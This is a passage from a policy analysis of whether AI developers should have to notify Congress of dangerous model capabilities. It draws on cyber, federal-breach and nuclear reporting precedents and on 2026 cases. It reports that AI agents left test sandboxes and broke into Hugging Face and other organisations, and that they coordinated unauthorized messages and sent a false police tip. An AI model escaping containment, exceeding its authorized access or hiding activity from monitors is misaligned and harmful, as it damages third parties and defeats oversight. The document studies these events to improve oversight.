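The duty is also narrow. The committees receive the results of a legal review, which need not assess how much damage the capability could do or how easily someone could steal it. The word "weapon" also excludes many capabilities. Chesney (2019), in *Military Cyber Operations*, cites an Army regulation that defines a cyber weapon as a capability intended to injure or kill people or to physically damage or destroy property. That definition would exclude software that only disables a network. It would also exclude a general-purpose AI model that testing showed could attack a power grid, because its developer had not intended it as a weapon. A notice law for AI would have to depend on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer intended.

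Much of what the Pentagon sends the committees is secret, so the public evidence of how well these duties work is mostly complaints. FCW's *House committee pushes for a window into cyberwar* (2019) reported that a House Armed Services subcommittee had written that the Pentagon's definition and threshold for notices did not match the committee's intent. Jamil Jaffer, a former Senate aide, thought this meant members believed they were not being told enough. Later that year Congress limited the duty to operations of medium or high risk. Chesney suggested that minor notices had been taking up too much of everyone's time, but said he was only guessing. Both could be right, since a committee can get many notices about minor operations and still not be told about important ones.

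In *The Bloody Nose*, Ali (2019) argued that section 395 would not change oversight of some cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Members of Congress also wanted to know who could order an operation, and a 2019 House provision would have required notice within 15 days whenever leaders delegated certain cyber authorities. C4ISRNET's *White House objects to new cyber proposal from Congress* (2019) reported that the administration opposed the provision as a threat to operations and to the President's right to keep privileged information from Congress.

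The administration had reserved the same right when the 2017 notice duties became law. In *Statement by President Donald J. Trump on H.R. 2810*, President Trump listed these duties among several provisions he would apply consistently with his constitutional authority to withhold information that could harm national security. A 48-hour deadline is much clearer than "in a timely fashion", but a President can still claim an exception.

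Congress has since given the Defense Department new work on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a team that will set testing and security standards for the department's AI models, and a task force on isolated environments for experimenting with them. None of the provisions it describes requires the department to tell Congress when a test reveals a dangerous capability.

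### Breaches of federal computer systems

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 offers better evidence, because auditors have published what agencies did under it. The law (44 U.S.C. § 3554) requires a federal agency to tell Congress of a "major incident" within seven days after there is "a reasonable basis to conclude" that one has occurred. The agency must send more information as it learns it. The notice goes to three House committees (oversight, homeland security and science), two Senate committees (homeland security and commerce), and the committees that authorize and fund the agency.

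The starting point for the seven days is well chosen. An agency cannot put off the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion, because an auditor can establish afterward when the evidence was good enough. An auditor did so at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. In October 2015 the FDIC's monitoring software detected that a departing employee had copied more than 1,200 sensitive documents, including bank customers' Social Security numbers, to a portable drive. The FDIC decided that the incident was not major, but its inspector general's office disagreed. *The FDIC's Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents* (FDIC Office of Audits and Evaluations, 2016) found that the agency had reasonable grounds to call the incident major by December 2, 2015. The FDIC told Congress on February 26, 2016, a week after the auditors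 raised the matter and 11 weeks after the deadline.

The FDIC had relied on reasons to think that harm was unlikely, but the official guidance did not list those reasons among the factors for deciding whether an incident was major. The notice also understated the danger, and the auditors found that some of its reassurances lacked evidence or conflicted with what the agency knew. Without the audit, Congress might never have heard about this incident or six similar ones. The findings on this case prompted the FDIC to review similar incidents while the audit was still under way, and the agency reported the other six to Congress between March and May 2016.

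An agency may meet the deadline and still report long after a problem began, because the reporting period cannot start until someone notices the problem. Nossaman's *Major Security Breach Reported* describes a case at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator. An employee downloaded more than 10,000 records in November 2015, shortly before retiring, and the agency did not discover this until September 2016. A dangerous AI capability could go unnoticed in the same way if nobody tested for it.

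Deciding which incidents must be reported has caused more trouble than the deadline for reporting them. The statute leaves the definition of "major incident" to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and each agency decides which of its own incidents qualify. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Senate Report 117-274* (2022), agencies recorded 31,107 cybersecurity incidents in fiscal year 2018 and reported none of them to Congress as major. They reported three in 2019 and six in 2020, out of about 30,000 each year. These low numbers do not prove that agencies hid anything, since most incidents are minor.

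Agencies' reporting of the SolarWinds breach is harder to excuse. Hackers had entered several agencies' networks through the same company's software. Some agencies declared a major incident, while others that were publicly known to be affected did not, and some notices came late. Senator Gary Peters, then the senior Democrat on the committee, wrote to 26 agencies to ask whether the hackers had reached them. The committee approved a bill that would have put the definition of a major incident into statute and required the National Cyber Director to declare one at every affected agency when incidents shared a cause. Congress did not enact it, so the Office of Management and Budget still sets the definition. If several AI companies found the same dangerous capability at about the same time, a law that let each company decide whether its finding had to be reported could produce equally patchy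 notices.

### Accidents at nuclear plants

These duties all fall on the government. For a danger that arises in a private company, the closest precedent is the system for nuclear plants. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate these plants. Section 208 of the act requires the NRC to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress. These are unscheduled incidents or events that the NRC determines to be significant for public health or safety.

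A company that runs a reactor must tell the NRC within an hour if it declares an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events. It must also file a written report on a wider range of events within 60 days. The NRC then decides which events are significant enough to report to Congress. For each one, it must give the date, place, nature, likely consequences and causes, and any action to prevent another. These reports were quarterly until a 1995 change in the law made them annual. The statute also requires the NRC to give the public the basic facts, as far as reasonably possible, within 15 days of learning of an abnormal occurrence. A member of Congress who relied on the annual report could therefore learn of an event months after the public did.

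Most recent entries concern medical errors, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose of radiation, because the NRC also regulates radioactive material in hospitals. The annual report is a useful record of what went wrong and what the NRC did about it, but Congress could hardly use it to respond to an emergency.

The first step can also fail to prevent an accident even when the company reports promptly. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The NRC knew about the event, and an engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that it could happen again with worse results. The warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made much the same mistake in March 1979,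 and part of the reactor's core melted. People at other plants with the same design most needed to hear about the near-miss, and a report to Congress would have helped them only if somebody had passed it on.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can demand prompt reports because nobody may run a commercial reactor without its license, and it can fine a company or order a plant to shut down. AI developers need no such federal license, so an agency that received their reports would need another way to penalize a company that failed to report.

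## The view that public disclosure and ordinary oversight are enough

Congress created these duties because it doubted it would otherwise hear about dangers in time. People who see no need for a similar law on AI can argue that companies already publish a great deal about their models, and that reporters and researchers tend to find what the companies leave out. Congress can write letters, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and listen to whistleblowers, as it does on other subjects. Federal practice in 2026 was close to this arrangement, so that year's events are a fair test of how well it works.

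### The case for publicity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. There was no federal notification law, but the company withheld the model from the public, published a detailed safety report, briefed the government and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave early access to companies that could repair the flaws. *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial, praised this as "exactly the kind of public-spirited process" one would hope for.

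Publication also reaches people a confidential notice would miss. A Gang of Eight notice leaves out the other 527 members of Congress, and the eight can hardly discuss it. A published report reaches every member, as well as the hospitals and software companies that must protect themselves. Members can quote it at a hearing or use it to win votes for a bill. Tolomia (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang are heading to Capitol Hill*, described two proposals circulating a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. One would let federal authorities halt AI models, and the other, from six House members of both parties, would require independent security audits. Supporters would have found it hard to campaign for either proposal based on a secret briefing.

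Perhaps the best argument for publicity is that it makes other companies check their own records. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found that its own models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In an August letter to the heads of three AI companies, Sanders (2026) noted that Meta had also reported an escape after an internal review. Anthropic might not have reviewed its transcripts if OpenAI had told only a congressional committee in confidence.

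Publication also seemed reasonably fast at first sight. OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it, and Anthropic published its findings a week after starting its review. For comparison, federal agencies have seven days to tell Congress about a major breach of their own systems.

### How Congress learned about Mythos

An Anthropic official said in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that the company had briefed senior officials across the US government on Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities before any external release. The company's discussions included two executive branch bodies, CISA and CAISI, but the official did not mention Congress.

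On April 7, the day of the announcement, Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, applauded the companies in Project Glasswing for sharing information. *Warner Statement on Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) does not indicate whether he had known about the model earlier.

The first briefings with a known date came 16 days later, on April 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI, which had its own new model for cybersecurity work, said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do. Some staff may therefore have heard about Mythos before April 7, but the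 company did not say so. It is not clear from the public record whether any member of Congress knew about the model before the announcement.

A statute could make a company offer legislators a briefing, but it would not ensure that they attend. Anthropic gave members of the Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos on May 13, five weeks after its announcement. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the absentees included Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez. Ogles planned a hearing, and committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing.

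The most alarming claim about Mythos reached Congress by another route, through General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reported that by mid-May he had briefed Warner and the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman, Tom Cotton. The public learned some of what Rudd had told Warner when Warner spoke at a Senate banking committee hearing on June 11. Warner said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to The Next Web (2026). Capacity reports that a source told the Associated Press the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

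The difference greatly affects how worried someone should be, and most members had no way to settle it. Rudd's briefing of the committee's two leaders resembled the Gang of Four custom. Anthropic's publications could not supply the missing information, because the tests concerned the government's own classified systems.

Government testing also became less public during the year. In June, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of the order. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That month the Commerce Department also made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it had to disable both models worldwide. Warner and four other Democratic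 senators later complained that the department and the company had negotiated for 18 days out of public view. In the Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they wrote that an administration using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress "fully apprised". In August, Warner, one of the best-informed senators on intelligence, was asking what standards the government had applied in June.

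### How Congress learned about the July incidents

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other companies' systems. The sequence of events is clearest in letters from members of Congress, including one to OpenAI that the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) released in August and one that Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent in September.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who revealed it |
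|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An intruder, probably an AI agent, had entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | The intruder was a set of OpenAI models under test | OpenAI |
| July 28 | The models had also entered accounts on other services | OpenAI and reporters |
| July 30 | Anthropic's models had entered three organizations' systems, the earliest in April | Anthropic |
| August 4 | Both companies' models had acted outside their instructions in British government tests | UK AI Security Institute |
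| August 26 | The OpenAI incident was much larger than first described and had begun in May | OpenAI and METR |
| Early September | Agents had left nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website | Outside researchers |

Outsiders supplied much of this, as supporters of public disclosure would expect. Rivals and peers also pressed for more details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for disclosure three days after OpenAI's first post.

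There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic told any member of Congress about these incidents before publishing. On July 31, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Ogles and Ramirez asked the company for a briefing. They led the House subcommittee responsible for cybersecurity, so they were obvious people to tell, but their letter relied entirely on OpenAI's post and news stories (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due in Washington that week, and Warner's office confirmed the visit without describing the agenda. A private call to a member before July 21 is possible, but nobody seems to have mentioned one.

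The executive branch knew at least a little more. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had received a briefing, but did not give the briefing's date.

OpenAI's July announcement was also seriously incomplete. In a follow-up letter to the company, Casar (2026) listed what later reports revealed. Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated, and about 700 took part in the attack. Agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26, eight weeks before the company told the public. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued both times.

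Some of this may be because the investigation was still under way in July, and a company can't publish what it hasn't yet worked out. But in a parallel letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) cited OpenAI's own report that an internal team saw the models' unauthorized communication in late May and that nobody escalated it. Blumenthal added that, according to the researchers who found the messages on the German website, OpenAI seemed to have known about that activity by June and taken steps to cut off access. If so, the company kept quiet about it for months. The activity became public because the agents had left their messages where strangers could read them.

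### Letters, answers and investigations

The largest congressional response came on August 10, when Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California led letters from House Democrats to OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter, which had 23 questions, and 22 of them also signed the Anthropic letter, which had 17. The signers wanted both companies to release their logs publicly and to answer by August 24. They asked Anthropic whether it had learned of its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Rozen (2026) noted in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that the signers also wanted hearings and that the Trump administration had said very little in public.

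Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI a week later. Both companies gave some information but did not release their logs. Casar called both replies insufficient and set a new deadline of September 15 (Office of Rep. Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

OpenAI largely pointed to material already public, including a conference presentation, a blog post and the reports of outside investigators. Casar complained that the company had not revealed how often its models had reached the internet without authorization, although OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities" in May and June in a footnote to its reply. OpenAI also did not say how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its limits. Anthropic did not answer that question either, and did not fully explain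 its rules for when to report an incident to the government.

The 29 members of Congress had also asked in writing whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident, and according to Casar the reply named none. Yet KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg in July that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI therefore gave Bloomberg more information on this point than it gave the members.

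Casar was a critic with a stake in the debate, as he would soon sponsor a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and some of these demands went too far. Full logs of a successful break-in could help someone repeat it and might contain the victims' data. OpenAI's technical report was substantial enough that Casar asked Anthropic to publish one "of comparable depth". But a company could disclose how many times its models had escaped without revealing anything about attack methods. A legislator would need that number to judge whether the July incidents were unusual, and the letters did not produce it.

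Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on September 9 about limits on the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Citing *The New York Times*, he said OpenAI had given the investigators data from only one week. Casar said they had six days of supervised access and could examine the period from June 26 to July 13. On either account, they could not examine the first breach in May, which shows that the access a company grants limits what an outside audit can find. Blumenthal also asked when the safety committee of OpenAI's board had learned of the breaches.

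The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee with jurisdiction over disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). That is more or less the case for relying on publicity, but Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had controlled what the investigators could see.

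All these were requests, which a company may answer as vaguely as it likes. A subpoena would carry legal force, but the majority party controls those in the House, and the Democrats who signed the August letters were in the minority. Casar had been asking for a hearing since late July, when a second technology company said that OpenAI's model had attacked it, as Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* reported. Ordinary oversight therefore depends heavily on who chairs the committee. A duty to notify could get the information to members of both parties, whichever was in charge.

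Publicity moved opinion in Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several new bipartisan efforts in mid-September. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal program to evaluate AI systems, and told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that ten House members from both parties also argued that voluntary self-reporting was insufficient. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its long recess. Confidential notice to a few members would probably have put even less pressure on him. Still, many of the members who learned about AI dangers through voluntary disclosure concluded that it was not enough.

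### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what a company leaves out of its public disclosures, if the law protects them from retaliation. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has done this since January 2026, but only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, "a federal authority", or someone inside the company with power over them or over the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

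This protection may not cover an engineer who discovers an alarming capability while doing unrelated work. The statute does not mention Congress by name, so it is debatable whether a member of Congress counts as "a federal authority." The provision also does not cover disclosures to the press. Federal law already protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell a member of Congress about securities fraud, but a dangerous capability need not involve fraud.

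The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House, would give insiders a much clearer route. It lists members and committees of Congress among those an employee or contractor may speak to. It would cover failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI as well as violations of federal law, so the employee would not have to show that the company had broken a rule. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide in time, go to court.

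In 2026, insiders mostly took their warnings to the public. Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X in September that he was resigning because the companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. His warning and those of other employees seem to have done a lot to prompt the September bills. But the warnings, as they reached Congress, were mainly about the companies' priorities. Legislators could not learn from them what each model could do or when the company had found out.

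Whistleblower protection works better alongside a reporting duty than in place of one. If the law requires a company to report a dangerous capability and the company fails to, an employee who speaks up is exposing a violation, which is the easiest kind of disclosure to protect. Without that duty, the employee has to show that the danger itself was serious enough, and may later have to argue this in court.

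### How much a duty would add

The main objection to relying on public disclosure is that companies choose what to disclose and when. OpenAI was candid in September that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable" than earlier ones, but it disclosed this on the day of the launch. Anthropic's visa episode began in May but became public only in October. Companies can also choose which outsiders check their work. The UK AI Security Institute had revealed some of the summer's incidents, and in September Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British safety institute for testing.

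Companies that say nothing are harder to assess. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, but that other developers might also have had them. Meta's later report confirmed this. California's incident-reporting rule did not help with the Hugging Face case because, according to KQED, it covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running.

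Defenders of the present approach can argue that a notification duty would add little for companies that already disclose, and Anthropic's case partly supports them. Anthropic did not detect its first incident for about three months, and a law requiring notice within days of discovery would not have shortened that delay. Congress would have learned of the incident at most a week earlier, because Anthropic announced it a week after starting its review.

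The reply is weaker for OpenAI, because a team there saw the unauthorized communication in late May. Under the "reasonable basis" test for breaches of federal computer systems, OpenAI would have had a reason to require staff to escalate such observations. An auditor could later have asked why the company had not reported in June. Congress might have heard about the communication before the attack on Hugging Face, when it could still have asked what the company was doing to contain its models.

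A duty could also specify what a notice must contain. The House Democrats had to guess which questions to ask, and the companies decided which to answer. A statute could require a count of similar events and the date when staff first noticed the problem, and penalize omissions. Giving notice about Mythos would have been even simpler, because Anthropic was already briefing senior officials before release and could have notified a few committees at the same time with little extra work.

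The reply is also somewhat weak because a duty that changed little for companies that already disclose would not burden them much either. It would mainly affect companies that keep quiet. A more serious worry is that companies would start to treat a confidential notice as a substitute for publication. If a lawyer had advised OpenAI to inform a committee and post nothing, Congress would have had its notice, but Anthropic and Meta might never have searched their own records. A notification law could reduce that risk by requiring a public version within a set time, or at least by forbidding companies to cite the notice as a reason to withhold information from others. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, saw no conflict between the two approaches. It asked Congress for immediate public hearings and a law on mandatory incident reporting in a Tech Policy Press article about the Hugging Face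 incident.

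## The view that the executive branch should collect reports by agreement

In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration began building a system to collect reports of AI incidents without asking Congress for a law. Companies promise to cooperate, officials design the reporting channel, and regulators are more lenient with some of those who report. Supporters expect this to work sooner than a statute and to produce more candid reports, but how it would benefit legislators is much less clear.

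### What the administration put in place

On September 29, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such an order binds agencies, because the President directs them, but puts no duty on companies.

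Six companies signed the White House accord the same day. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. The Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord is one page long and originally had no penalties or timeline, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

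Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description because a court probably wouldn't enforce it. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a signatory for misleading the public if it falsely claimed to have commissioned a safety audit. On December 3, the signatories accepted deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Besides the end-of-December date for hiring auditors, they set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a signatory has broken its promise, although they don't make the promise enforceable.

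Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post at the start of October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group answers to the President and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority or budget. Its leaders keep the powers of their own offices, but the group cannot order a company to do anything.

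On October 9, after Anthropic revealed the visa applications, the Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that it would not tolerate delay. It did not define an incident or say who should receive the disclosure. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, pointed out that the Force threatened consequences without naming any.

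Though worded like a rule, the demand relies on existing law to punish a company that ignores it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubt that it is strong enough. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that the law has yet to settle whether developers must keep their models from helping to cause harm, or whether users share the blame for what they tell the models to do. Liability also tends to follow damage, so a company that kept quiet about a capability that had hurt nobody would face little risk of it.

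Michael made a more specific threat in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, saying he would use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies. The threat is serious because the government had already forced Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users of two models. But export controls exist to govern who may receive a technology, so a company might well challenge their use as a penalty for a late incident report.

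The Force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Michael's reporting system is supposed to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Four weeks later Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, so the system was evidently still unfinished.

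The day after the October meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents, which is also voluntary. According to Hoefer, a company that followed it would preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The guidance also sets up channels for sharing information about incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. Michael's system will cover a wider range of events, including attacks by outsiders.

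In November, the Force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026). It argued that existing cybersecurity standards might be out of date because AI was improving so fast. In December, a memo gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting of cyber threats, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026). An agency can usually hold back its own enforcement, but it cannot promise that state attorneys general or private plaintiffs will do the same.

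The leniency also seems meant mainly for the victims of attacks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes a discussion about encouraging critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America likewise refers to companies affected by AI-driven attacks. A power company that reported a break-in by an AI agent would presumably benefit, but the developer of that agent might not. If so, most of the relief in November went to companies other than the developers who had been threatened in October.

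### The case for collecting reports this way

The executive branch can start collecting reports by agreement much sooner than a statute can take effect. Congress passed the law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and the rule implementing it is still not in force. Within a week of its first demand for disclosure, the Force assigned Michael to design a reporting process. Officials can also revise a voluntary system as they learn which reports are useful, which matters because the government had no official definition of a control incident until October.

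The officials who receive the reports can also keep them secret and understand them. The NSA has cleared staff and secure networks, and both it and CAISI have people who can assess AI models. If a company reported that its model had found a new way to attack power grids, officials could check the claim and warn grid operators.

Agencies can also share information with companies, for example if an intelligence agency knows that foreign hackers are trying to steal a particular model. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a report on its annual bill, that giving leading AI vendors and researchers faster security clearances, or one-time access to secrets, would "dramatically enhance" the country's ability to counter foreign threats involving AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council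 on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but safety and public trust will require collaboration with the government and others.

The argument from candor is probably the most important. A good incident report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer observes that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a strong reason to let its lawyers write the report, while one that expects leniency might also mention near-misses that outsiders would never have discovered.

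The administration's own choices have weakened this argument. When Trump named Ferguson to help lead the Force, Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments. Either company would therefore be reporting any new escape to a group that includes the head of the agency investigating the earlier ones. Given that conflict, Michael's threats, and the doubt about whether developers qualify for leniency, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to report as little as possible.

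Some existing legal protection for sharing information may also disappear. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies' defensive monitoring, which might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. Reuters reported in November that the law was due to expire in December.

The late disclosures of 2026 are not encouraging either, although some of the delay came before the companies knew about the incidents. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. An instruction to disclose incidents immediately would have shortened only the time between detection and disclosure, unless it also led the company to look harder for incidents.

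Mandatory rules have not solved these problems, and a badly designed law can miss as much as a voluntary system does. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that current systems do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated, even though several jurisdictions already require reporting. California's reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about it, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

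But a law can at least cover companies that don't want to take part. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign the accord, and companies that did sign can stop cooperating at any time. The companies that join are also likely to be the ones most willing to disclose anyway.

### Whether Congress would see the reports

As publicly described, the arrangement does not give any legislator a right to see an incident report. At least one member of the Gang of Eight, House Speaker Mike Johnson, attended the White House lunch for technology executives on September 29, the day of the accord, but his attendance does not entitle him to know what the companies later tell the Force.

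However, the choice of Clayton as chair may give Congress some legal leverage. The law already requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. One could argue that this duty covers companies' reports to a body he leads. That argument works only if the duty applies to Clayton's work on the Force, collecting the reports is an intelligence activity, the right agency holds them, and keeping the committees informed includes telling them what the reports contain.

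Clayton is certainly subject to the duty, because Section 3092 of Title 50 applies to the director and to the heads of all agencies involved in intelligence activities. It covers those activities by any "department, agency, or entity" of the government, so the administration could not easily avoid it by pointing out that the Force has no formal place in government. But the duty covers only intelligence activities, not everything the director does, and his chairing a task force does not make it an intelligence agency.

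It is much harder to show that collecting these reports is an intelligence activity. The National Security Act defines intelligence to include foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Foreign intelligence concerns the abilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organizations and people. Counterintelligence protects against spying, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers or terrorists. If Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had stolen a model, the report would probably qualify. A report that its model had submitted visa applications probably would not, because it concerns an American company's product malfunctioning in a test.

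The committees could argue that the act covers dangerous AI capabilities. The definition uses the word "includes", so it might also cover other kinds of information. The act also has a broader category, national intelligence, which covers threats to the United States and its people whether or not they come from abroad. An AI agent capable of disabling a power grid might fit that description. But this is a generous reading of a law about spying, and the administration could reasonably resist it.

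The answer might also depend on which agency receives a company's report. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so the committees could make a decent case for seeing how it gathers and uses what companies tell it. They would have a much weaker claim to a report that went only to NIST, a standards body in the Commerce Department. Michael's system belongs to neither agency, and although the Pentagon has large intelligence operations, he runs its research and engineering. If two companies reported the same problem to different agencies, the committees could therefore have a stronger claim to hear about one report than the other.

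Even if collecting the reports counts as an intelligence activity, the committees might not learn what is in them. Officials could claim to have met their duty to inform the committees by describing only the reporting program and its general results. The duty also covers significant intelligence failures, but an AI company's failure to contain a model is not one, except perhaps when an intelligence agency should have foreseen it. Section 3092 also requires agencies to hand over material the committees request, but only if it concerns intelligence activities, so the dispute over whether the reports qualify would come up again.

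The existing duty therefore probably covers reports of foreign theft or attacks, and perhaps some of the NSA's work with developers, but probably not the events that caused most of the alarm in 2026, when American models misbehaved in American companies' tests. The committees can still ask Clayton about those events, and he has a reason to answer because they approve his agencies' budgets. But such requests are ordinary oversight, with the same weaknesses as the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic.

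### The 2027 intelligence bills

The annual intelligence authorization bill would be an obvious place to settle the matter. The Senate Intelligence Committee's version for fiscal year 2027 has a whole title on AI, and several of its sections would require agencies to tell Congress something:

| Section of the Senate bill | What Congress would receive |
|---|---|
| 702 | A report on intelligence agencies' use of AI in choosing and striking lethal targets |
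| 705 | Recurring reports on novel uses of AI by intelligence agencies, before they deploy the technology |
| 707 and 708 | Research findings on how agencies' use of AI could cause accidental escalation, and on how hostile AI systems might interact with their own |
| 709 | An analysis of the risks of exporting AI technology, at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a license |
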